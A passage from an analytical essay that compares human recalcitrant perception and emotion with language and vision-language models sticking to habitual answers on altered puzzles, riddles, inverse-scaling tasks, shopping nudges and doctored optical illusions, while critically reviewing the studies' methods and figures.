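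Buchanan and Foster's tests without reasoning support this explanation. Position never determined the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It determined 14% of choices that involved a trade-off, and 42% of choices where the models valued the two portfolios about equally. Position therefore seems to work mostly as a tie-breaker. If the model finds a good reason to prefer one option while reasoning, position has little effect. If it doesn't, it may argue for the option it already favoured. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias.

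A habit of picking A that only breaks ties is a poor match for recalcitrant fear, which persists even when a person judges that there is no danger. A model that picks A from two equally attractive portfolios has not judged B to be better, so the habit doesn't conflict with its judgement.

### Nudges on agents that operate screens

Online shops use such habits when they preselect a product or label it as popular. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether these nudges also influence agents, meaning models that operate a web browser for a user. They ran 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop, where every agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product in each pair for a third of the agents, marked one as having the highest customer satisfaction for another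 third, and showed the rest neither nudge. In each group, half the agents ran with reasoning off and half with it set to high.

The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Each product was the favoured one for half the agents, so any preference between the products cancelled out. As expected, agents in the group without a nudge chose the favoured product about half the time.

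Agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% of the time with high reasoning. They followed the satisfaction label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both results from dual-process theory. They expected reasoning to counteract a default, which works automatically, but to strengthen the effect of a label, which gives the agent information to consider.

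Individual models differed a good deal. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, so reasoning removed the default's influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept every default. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed it, so its rate couldn't rise. Halimeh and colleagues noticed that reasoning weakened the influence of defaults mainly in the larger models and strengthened the label's influence mainly in the smaller ones, but they treat this as tentative because they hadn't predicted it.

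Even with reasoning off, an agent opens pages, compares products and reviews its choices over several steps, any of which may affect what it buys, so its choice isn't quite a direct answer. The reasoning setting did make a difference when the same six models counted letters in words, with accuracy rising from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with it on high.

It is also debatable whether following the satisfaction label is a bias. Someone who sends an agent to buy tomatoes would probably want it to consider what other customers thought, especially if it knew little else about the products. Keeping a default can also be reasonable when the agent has no preference. The experiment shows that reasoning changes which cues affect a choice, but the agents had no clear reason to reject the favoured product. Buying the preselected brand after the user had asked for the other one would be much closer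 to persistence.

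## Puzzles and rules altered so that the habitual answer is wrong

Researchers can give a model a clear reason to reject its usual answer by taking a problem that appears many times in its training data and changing one condition so that the answer becomes wrong. They leave most of the wording alone and count how often the model still gives the usual answer.

In the traditional river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of them. If he leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings: he takes the goat over, returns, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns, and takes the goat over again. In 2024, Sean Williams and James Huckle changed the puzzle so that the boat has room for everything, and the farmer can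 take all three across in one trip. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) reprints the set of questions that includes this version. A model that still gives the seven-crossing plan has solved the old puzzle. That plan would keep the goat and the cabbage safe, and it is wrong only because the new question asks how the farmer can do it "efficiently".

*LLM+AL* (2025) reports on a different variant, whose shortest solution takes six steps instead of seven. The GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra all solved the traditional puzzle and failed the variant. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved both.

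A model might fail an altered puzzle because the new version is too hard for it. To guard against this, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) pairs 97 well-known puzzles with similar-looking versions that have the difficulty removed. Every model did much better on the originals. The paper also rewrites each easy version with a new setting and the same logic. If a model fails the easy version but solves the rewritten one, it can do the reasoning, and the familiar wording probably misled it.

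Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar pattern when they tested eleven models on 25 logic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating a memorised solution that no longer applied.

### Right answers that are improbable text

A habit can also be more general than a memorised solution. McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that because language models first learn to predict the next token, probability should affect them even on tasks where it is irrelevant, such as reversing a list of words. Reversing "mat the on sat cat the" gives an ordinary sentence, while reversing most lists gives nonsense, but the rule is equally simple in both cases. Models still did better when the correct output was a probable sequence of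 words.

The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested OpenAI's o1 on four tasks, including reversal and decoding simple ciphers. The model was still substantially more accurate when the correct output was probable text. It also used more reasoning tokens when the correct output was improbable, which suggests those examples were harder for it.

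These results show that learned expectations affect accuracy, but not necessarily that they conflict with the rule. A model that has decoded half of an ordinary sentence can guess the rest. It can't do this with an improbable sentence, so it may make more mistakes even when no habitual answer competes with the right one. Altered puzzles are better evidence of a conflict because we can predict which wrong answer habit would produce.

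### Instructions to break a habit

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. In one winning task, Memo Trap, the prompt is an instruction to give a quotation that ends in "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The correct next word is "heavy", not the usual "fonder". In another, Redefine, π is redefined as 462 and the model must give its first digit, so the answer is 4, not 3. In a third, Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Human checkers agreed with all the intended answers in the samples they saw.

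The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the two possible continuations, so the model had no chance to reason first. On Memo Trap, larger models did steadily worse in most model families. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the smallest model in each family scored above chance, but in over half the families the largest scored at or below chance.

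McKenzie and colleagues explain this as a competition between what a model learned in training and the instructions in the prompt, with larger models relying more on training. But the small models could have scored better without being better at following instructions, because a model that barely knows the quotation is unlikely to write "fonder", and "heavy" is already in the prompt. A model has to learn a good deal before it can make this mistake, as with the tempting answers that Hagendorff and colleagues studied.

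Training models to follow instructions did not reliably help either. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in two model families trained this way. These models may have learned to correct users' text as well as follow their requests.

Later models reversed many of these trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell and then recovered as models grew. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend became U-shaped or flat on every task, and written reasoning steps improved results further.

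In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran nine of the tasks on the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three did better on Resisting Correction as they reasoned for longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini also improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. On Redefine, Claude improved and the other two stayed about the same. For these short instructions, reasoning usually weakened the habit or had little effect on it.

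### Models that change the question back

Longer problems give a model more opportunity to reason its way back to a familiar solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle in which the pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning gave that answer, but a reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, took the phrase to mean "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. Another question included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

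Jang and colleagues built a set of 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems. To separate misreading from reverting, they had another model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether it had registered the changed condition. They then calculated

p-pass@1 = correct answers with the condition registered / all answers with the condition registered

The table gives results for the altered puzzles. A low score means that models often registered the condition and still answered incorrectly. The last column multiplies the share of answers that registered the condition by the error rate among those answers.

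| Model | Extended reasoning | Condition registered | Correct when registered (p-pass@1) | Registered but wrong, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 84.2% | 74.3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 96.3% | 38.3% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Off | 80.0% | 66.2% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 | On | 97.3% | 51.7% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 94.1% | 70.1% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 94.1% | 69.4% | 29% |
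| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 89.3% | 80.0% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 79.7% | 65.9% | 27% |

With extended reasoning on, Qwen3-32B registered the altered condition more often but was much less likely to answer correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results hardly changed. The prompt told every model to reason step by step, so the models reasoned in writing even with extended reasoning off. The experiment therefore compares ordinary written reasoning with the much longer reasoning that reasoning models learn in training. It suggests that longer reasoning can bring back a habitual solution that shorter reasoning avoids.

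The mathematics results are less reliable. At least two of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have wrong reference answers, so a model that solved them correctly would be marked wrong. One answer accepts x = −1 as a solution to an equation whose denominator is x² − 1, which would mean dividing by zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84.

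The same caution applies to two further experiments on altered mathematics problems. In the first, Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and made it answer original and altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its p-pass@1 rose from 33% to 54% on the altered problems but fell from 75% to 31% on the originals. Shorter reasoning therefore isn't a general remedy, since hard problems need the steps it removes. In the second experiment, more reasoning helped o4-mini on altered problems from another mathematics set, raising its score from 39% at low effort to 53% at high effort.

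They also told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it had to follow the instructions as written. The best of three such hints raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33% to 45%. This partial improvement is hard to reconcile with a component that instructions cannot influence. It fits better with the idea that answers compete and the prompt can change their relative strength, although the hint might also have worked by prompting the model to reread the question.

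### Overlooking a change and explaining it away

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle reveals a conflict only if the model took the alteration into account. If it answers the river-crossing question with seven crossings and never mentions the size of the boat, it may have treated the question as the familiar one, in which case nothing opposed the habitual answer. Similarly, a person's fear of a dog is recalcitrant only if it persists despite her belief that the dog is harmless.

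The rabbit example is different because the reasoning mentions the infertility before changing it from permanent to temporary. The model had the information but still reverted to the familiar puzzle. Its final answer is consistent with its final interpretation of the question because it changed the interpretation first. Similarly, a person who fears a dog she has judged harmless might change her judgment to match her fear and decide that the dog is dangerous.

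The change of interpretation may even be reasonable, since people often misremember famous puzzles and a user who writes "permanently" could have meant something else. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting a user error is not wrong in itself. But this suspicion is harder to defend after their hint ruled out typing errors, so the failures that remained are better evidence of a habit.

Gema and colleagues print a reasoning trace in which Claude Opus 4 states the right answer and then abandons it. The user has a board game and a video game, and the model must say how many games there are. The prompt also includes irrelevant probabilities. With extended reasoning off, the model answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote that "this could mean you have exactly one board game and one video game". It then treated the figures of 13% and 61% as possible clues, multiplied 13 by 2 and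 considered 26. Later it returned to the simple reading and noted that two games satisfied every condition, but its final answer was 26.

This trace is clearer evidence of a conflict than an answer that ignores the altered condition, because the model had worked out the correct answer and explained why it fitted. The model's fast answer was 2, and 26 appeared only during the reasoning, so this isn't quite a case of the fast answer persisting. Instead, the model seems to have kept expecting that numbers in a mathematical question are there to be used. It gave that as its reason at the end, writing that the word "calculate" suggested a calculation. That written reason may not be what produced the answer, though, and the trace alone can't show whether it was.

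### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Gema and colleagues tested whether such errors become more common as models reason for longer. They wrote 2,500 counting questions like the one about the games, all with the answer 2, and added one to five distracting pieces of mathematics to each. In one set of runs, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In another, they had each model answer each question five times and ranked the attempts by length.

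Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. When a question had five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less.

Ranking attempts by length cannot show that length causes errors, since a confused model will probably write more. On a set of logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer attempts, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning. Asking for different amounts of reasoning is therefore the better test, although the researchers told the models to use all their thinking tokens, which might have suggested that the questions were hard. But the Claude models still got worse on the counting questions as the token budget grew, even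 when they were told they didn't need to use all of it.

Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes to test whether models were applying memorised methods. In one question, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Models often began by writing that the problem resembled the birthday paradox and then tried to solve the paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse with longer reasoning. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, adding irrelevant puzzles to the question tended to increase accuracy, especially for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra material made the paradox harder to recognise. If the models had merely struggled with confusing questions, the added puzzles should have lowered their accuracy.

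This does not fit well with a simple version of the default-interventionist account, because in the paradox questions the habit seems to affect the reasoning itself. When the model recognises a problem, it recalls a method, and a longer chain of thought gives it more room to apply that method.

Reasoning can still help overall when a learned expectation is wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models about the effects of real policies, some of them counter-intuitive. In one well-known experiment, day-care centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. Models were right about this case only 39% of the time. A chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but only by about 5 on counter-intuitive cases. The paper suggests that the reasoning starts from the mistaken intuition and later steps only partly overcome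 it. That explanation is plausible, but counter-intuitive cases might also require knowledge that reasoning cannot supply.

### Riddles without a trick

The same kind of error was still common in several leading models from 2026 when they answered without extended reasoning. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday.

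Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were asked to answer both genuine riddles and altered versions of them, with a one-sentence explanation. Across 10 attempts at each question, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. They looked for a trick in about half of their answers to the altered riddles, and this accounted for 90.8% of their errors on those riddles.

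Memory of the original riddles probably contributed to the errors on altered ones. When Fascendini and colleagues showed models the first 40% of each riddle, some models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General weakness at riddles would not explain this difference.

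A hundred people made the opposite mistake from the models. They solved 80.5% of the altered riddles but only 50.5% of the genuine ones, often because they took a trick question literally. Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few responses from people who already knew the riddle, so the people, unlike the models, had no remembered trick to misapply. A closer comparison would use people who knew the originals well and had to answer the altered versions quickly.

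The one-sentence explanations can't show whether a model overlooked the change to Monday or noticed it and then reverted to the habitual answer. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, so the experiment also can't show what effect it would have had. Given the earlier results, extended reasoning might have removed some errors and introduced others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided this mistake. It gave literal answers to most of the altered riddles and scored 91% across both versions, although it did significantly better on the originals. Each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of its answers to the altered riddles. Some older failures had already faded in reasoning models by 2025. In one prize task, models must judge whether a conclusion follows from "if P then Q" and "not Q". Many large models scored near zero on it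 in the contest, but Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini later scored above 98% however long they reasoned.

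## Illusions reported in pictures that contain none

Vision-language models can also report an illusion where there isn't one. Given two lines of plainly different lengths with arrowheads on their ends, a model may answer that the lines are equal and that the difference is an illusion. It seems to recognise the Müller-Lyer figure and repeat the textbook description of it.

In people, that figure is the standard example of perception that resists knowledge. The model appears to make the opposite mistake, answering from what it knows about the figure regardless of the lines in the picture. But its knowledge can only have overridden the lengths of the lines if information about them reached the part of the model that writes the answer.

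Earlier research mostly tested whether models fall for illusions as people do. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, tested twelve versions of four models on pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair showed two balls of the same colour, but in the second, the surroundings made the balls look different to people. A human-like model would answer "same" for the first and "different" for the second. Many replies were wrong even for the first picture, but larger versions tended to come closer to the human answers. The test couldn't show whether a model gave those answers because the surroundings affected its vision as they affect ours, or because it recognised the illusion and knew what people report.

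### Ten illusions and their doubles

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) took ten well-known illusions and, for each, made a picture that resembles it but is exactly as it looks. He calls these pictures illusion-illusions. He gave the Müller-Lyer arrows shafts of radically different lengths, put real grey blobs in a grid whose crossings only seem to contain them, and replaced the drawing that can pass for a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. For every illusion except an elephant with an unclear number of legs, he also drew a simpler control picture to check that a model could answer that kind of question.

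Ullman showed the pictures to GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini Pro Vision and five other models and asked questions such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" It isn't obvious what an accurate answer to an illusion would be, so he scored each answer 1 if it matched what a person would say and 0 if it didn't. For a genuine illusion, a model could earn the point by reporting the illusory appearance or by saying that the picture was an illusion. For illusion-illusions and controls, it had to describe what was there. A model that gave the same answer to everything would average about a half.

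No model's answers resembled a person's. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini did best on the genuine illusions, but they also misidentified most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. The other five made mistakes on all three kinds of picture. When Ullman put "In the following visual illusion" before each question, the three leading models' scores on illusion-illusions and controls fell sharply, while the other five models' scores hardly changed. The added phrase is false for those pictures, so some of the drop may come from models deferring to the user, but deference can't explain the errors they made without the phrase.

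Ullman was surprised that the three leading models described some of the controls as illusions too, since he had meant the controls to be too simple to mislead anyone. He concluded that these controls were themselves illusion-illusions. This weakens the experiment somewhat, because if a model fails the control, its failure on the illusion-illusion might only mean that it is bad at comparing lengths or shades. But that weakness alone would not explain why a model describes a plain picture as an optical illusion.

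Ullman admits that a person who knows the classic illusions might glance at a doctored one and say "oh I know this one", but she would see her mistake if she looked more closely. He suspects that the models match a picture to similar ones from their training, and he compares this to the altered river-crossing puzzle. His study used only ten illusions, which is enough to show that the error exists but not how common it is.

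### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, ran a much larger test with counterfactual images, pictures of familiar things altered so that the usual answer about them is false. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions about the images, such as how many legs an animal had. All five models scored 100% on a set of unaltered pictures. On the counterfactual images their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the one the researchers had marked in advance as biased, usually the answer that would be right for the unaltered thing.

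| Pictures | Alteration | Correct answers | Biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and Chinese chess positions | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
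| Optical illusions | Half are originals; the other half have the opposite answer | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Invented grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The row for illusions mixes altered pictures with genuine ones and raises the overall accuracy. Without that row, the models averaged 11.4% correct and 80.1% biased answers.

Vo and colleagues also misreport this row in their text. They write that 78.02% of answers to the altered illusions wrongly followed the well-known answer and that accuracy on the same pictures was 23.74%, but these figures add up to more than 100%. Their table gives 78.02% as the accuracy on the *original* illusions and 23.74% as the accuracy on the altered ones. Since the questions were yes-or-no, at most 76.26% of answers to the altered illusions can have followed the well-known answer. The correction makes little difference to the finding that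 the models gave the textbook answer about three-quarters of the time, whether or not it was true.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed the reverse of the average pattern. It got 42.68% of the original illusions right and 65.91% of the altered ones, whereas GPT-4.1 got 92.17% and 5.05%. The original illusions may have misled Sonnet as they mislead people, or it may simply have leaned towards answering that things differ.

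A model's expectation about a picture needn't come from training. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell rises towards the centre, then changed one cell. The models couldn't have learned about that cell in training, but they often gave the number that the surrounding pattern implied.

The models' perfect score on unaltered pictures confirms that they knew the usual answers, as it was meant to, but not that they could count legs. A model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" without counting.

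People can count them. Vo and colleagues showed the altered animals to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds, with no time limit for answering. After 0.2 seconds, people got half of the animals right, and 34.44% of answers were the habitual ones. After 2 seconds, accuracy was 93.75% and almost none of the answers were habitual. So people have a version of the same habit when they only glance at a picture, but looking slightly longer corrects it.

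### Attempts to break the habit

Explicit instructions did little to stop the models from relying on what they already knew. When Vo and colleagues told them not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking them to double-check raised it to 19.75%.

Labelled examples helped GPT-4.1 more than o4-mini. Before asking about an altered animal, Vo and colleagues showed both models one four-legged and one five-legged animal, each correctly labelled. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.18% to 1.84%, and o4-mini sometimes wrote that the labels must be wrong. When the prompt described the labels as verified and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.81% and o4-mini 8.30%.

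GPT-4.1 probably counted less well than its score with the hint suggests. A model that has just seen a five-legged animal, and is told that the next one is unusual too, could guess "five" without counting. That guess would be right for the 68 mammals among the 91 animals. With the hint, o4-mini's habitual answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but nearly four-fifths of its answers were wrong in some other way, so it still rarely counted correctly.

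Removing the background worked better than any instruction. Vo and colleagues cut the animals and logos out of their photographs and stripped or changed the surroundings in the drawings. Average accuracy rose to 38.14%, and biased answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Printing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" over a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy to 12.56%. Both results suggest that recognising the subject contributes to the error. But about half of the biased answers that disappeared with the background were replaced by other wrong answers, so recognition can't explain all of the errors.

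As the reasoning got longer, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell. Biased answers kept getting rarer, so other mistakes again replaced some of them. Vo and colleagues only sorted the responses by length, so the extra length may not have caused the fall, as with Gema and colleagues' ranked attempts. o3 wrote no reasoning in 36.1% of cases.

Writing more text also doesn't give a model another look at the picture, since it can't rerun the image encoder without tools. With tools for cropping and enlarging the picture, o4-mini scored 25.08%, against 23.18% without them on the same high-resolution pictures. It used the tools for only 29.66% of the questions. It answered 51.59% of those correctly, but it chose when to use the tools and may have used them mainly where the alteration was easy to notice. Even with tools, it got only 8.33% of those animals right.

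Models trained to point at each thing they count did far better on the animals. Moondream-2B, a very small model, gives its count as a list of locations, and it got 74.36% right. Molmo-72B got 90.11% right in the cases where it pointed. Pointing doesn't solve the problem in general, since Moondream got none of the invented grids right. But the animal results show that a vision-language model can include an extra leg in its count if the task makes it locate each leg.

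### Whether the extra leg reaches the language model

A model could answer "four" for a five-legged dog for several reasons. The encoder may not pass on any information about the extra leg. The language model may receive that information but be too poor at counting to use it, so it gives the usual number. Or it may be able to use the information but answer from memory anyway, which is the only case where memory overrides the picture.

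Vo and colleagues tried to settle this by training probes to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals at three points in a model: the output of the encoder, the output of the small connecting network, and the last layer of the language model. They repeated the experiment with pictures of four or five rectangles. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
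|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connecting network | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model itself answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that vision encoders detect the alteration, but language models then override this visual information with memorised knowledge.

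They state this about vision-language models in general, but they probed only one, LLaVA-OneVision-S. It joins the SigLIP encoder to a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, tiny by current standards. It isn't one of the five models in the main test, and the probe can't show where the information goes in GPT-4.1 or o3.

LLaVA-OneVision-S, at least, seems to retain the information, since a classifier could still recover it from the last layer with 89.08% accuracy. But Vo and colleagues made the extra legs with an image editor, so the classifier may have learned partly from traces of editing. The plain rectangles shouldn't contain such traces, and the classifier did even better on them.

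But the rectangle results are a problem for the rest of the conclusion. Pictures have no usual number of rectangles for the model to memorise, yet it told four from five only 65.52% of the time, while the probe was almost perfect. So this model fails to use information that it has even when no familiar answer competes with it. Poor counting would also explain much of its failure on the animals, with the learned prior determining which wrong number it gives. The prior may cause additional errors, since the model did better on rectangles than on animals, but counting legs on a photographed dog is also a harder task. To show an override, Vo and colleagues would have to change the activations that encode the extra leg, or weaken whatever encodes the memory, and see whether the answer changed.

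### The same comparison without the familiar figure

Another way to tell override from weak vision is to ask for the same judgement with and without the parts that make a picture look like a famous illusion. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 27 illusions and 15 models in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. They altered such figures to change the true answer, for instance by making the central circles really differ in size. They also made a control for each version without the misleading surroundings. They asked each model whether the two targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted it as correct only if it got both questions right.

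| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Control for original | Control for altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.17% | 17.83% | 91.72% | 23.83% |

GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did about equally badly on the altered illusions, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5 detected about half of the differences in the controls, which lack the surroundings, and almost none in the altered illusions. Weak vision could explain the half it missed in the controls, but not the further 48 points it lost when the surroundings were present. Qwen2.5-VL-72B missed most of the differences even in the controls, and its score fell only 6 points further with the surroundings.

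Sun and colleagues summarise this with a ratio,

R = (accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered ones) / (the same difference for the controls)

ignoring signs and adding a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For GPT-5 it is 87.27 / 44.31, or 1.97. They attribute a ratio well above 1 to memory overriding vision, and a ratio below 1, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0.70, to limits in vision. Claude Opus 4.1 has a ratio of 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and vision. A ratio near 1 is thin evidence for that, because it only means that the two drops were about the same size. They have a better argument in how the models responded to stronger and weaker alterations. Opus's accuracy on the altered illusions varied with the strength of the alteration, while GPT-5's stayed between 0% and 5% throughout.

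Besides making a figure recognisable, surroundings such as a ring of extra circles could make the central circles harder to compare. A control with equally busy but unfamiliar surroundings would help to rule this out. People reliably saw the stronger differences despite the surroundings, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 could see them.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the targets carefully. For illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 63.97 points on altered pictures and fell by 84.30 on the originals. They describe this as an all-or-nothing switch from memory to visual analysis, but the targets in an original illusion of size are equal, so a model that compared them accurately would have kept saying so. GPT-5 may instead have changed its default answer from "same" to "different". Or it may have started using the image, with the surroundings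 distorting its estimate of size much as they distort ours. The result doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that an instruction can drastically change the habitual answer. The small effect of Vo and colleagues' similar instruction therefore doesn't mean that instructions in general can't change such habits.

### A correct line, then the wrong answer

If a model fails because it can't see a detail, letting it mark up the picture might help. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools for drawing lines, cropping, and placing parts of a picture side by side. They built the system for a competition whose first task used Sun and colleagues' illusions, some genuine and some altered. The rules prohibited retraining the models and, in that task, measuring the answer directly.

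Without tools, the models were almost always right about genuine illusions but scored well below chance on altered ones. Wang and Wang describe this as a bias towards "yes the illusion holds", which they found in every model and prompt they tried. They suspect the cause is imbalanced training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one, so appearance alone predicts the answer.

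One test with the tools used the Hering illusion, in which straight lines look curved against a fan of radiating lines. Wang and Wang told the model to draw a straight line beside the one in question and then look at the two together. It usually put the line in the right place, but in altered pictures where the original line visibly curved away from the new one, it often still answered that the original was straight.

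The transcripts establish that the curve was in the picture the model had just made, but not that the model saw it and ignored it. The model might have placed its line correctly from rough coordinates without having detected the bend. Wang and Wang didn't probe its activations to find out, and they give no accuracy figures for this failure or for the system as a whole.

The paper compares the Hering case to a task in which a tool reported the colour codes of two patches. When the codes differed by a single step, the model noted the difference but called the colours "effectively the same", which counted as an error. That answer seems reasonable for two greys that nobody could tell apart, particularly since image compression can create differences of that size. The Hering case is better evidence that a model can fail to draw the obvious conclusion from its own annotation.

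### Which way the failure runs

Knowing about the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't change how the lines look to a person, but it does determine what she says about their length. Knowledge also determines GPT-5's answer when it calls two plainly unequal circles equal, but here the knowledge doesn't apply, and the model should have used the picture to correct its answer. If a model's perception determined its answers and its knowledge couldn't affect that perception, it would make the opposite error. It would answer wrongly on every genuine illusion that affected its vision, but would correctly report five legs on a five-legged dog whatever it knew about dogs.

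The failure is therefore the reverse of the human one, because knowledge overrides what is in the picture. That knowledge need not have changed what the encoder registered. In LLaVA-OneVision-S the encoder's output still distinguished four legs from five, and in the usual design the encoder doesn't receive the question. The closest everyday comparison may be a writer with good eyesight who checks her own page and misses a repeated word, reporting the sentence she expected.

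The evidence for the alternative, that the image information is lost before it reaches the language model, varies by model. The probe is evidence against it for LLaVA-OneVision-S, although that model's trouble with rectangles suggests poor counting more than an override. Sun and colleagues' controls make an override likely for GPT-5, which could often make the comparison until the familiar figure appeared. The same controls suggest that weak vision causes most of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's errors. The reversed direction is therefore a fair description of some models' errors on some pictures, and the strongest evidence for it is GPT-5's errors on altered illusions.

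It is also unclear whether the response that prevails is closer to considered judgement or to habit. "Dogs have four legs" sounds like knowledge, which in the human cases belongs with considered judgement. But the model's answer may come from something closer to a habit triggered by a picture's overall look, which would resemble Gendler's account of fear on the glass walkway. If a model answers "same" because a picture looks like an Ebbinghaus figure, then a quick response to appearance has overridden more detailed information, and the conflict runs in the same direction as in the human cases.

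The results with backgrounds removed favour this description, since a belief about how many stripes Adidas uses doesn't depend on whether the logo is on a shoe. But the models mostly lack a belief that conflicts with the fast response. The visitor on the walkway believes the glass is safe and will say so, whereas a model that answers "four" has usually not stated anywhere that it can see five legs.

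### Newer models asked how a picture looks

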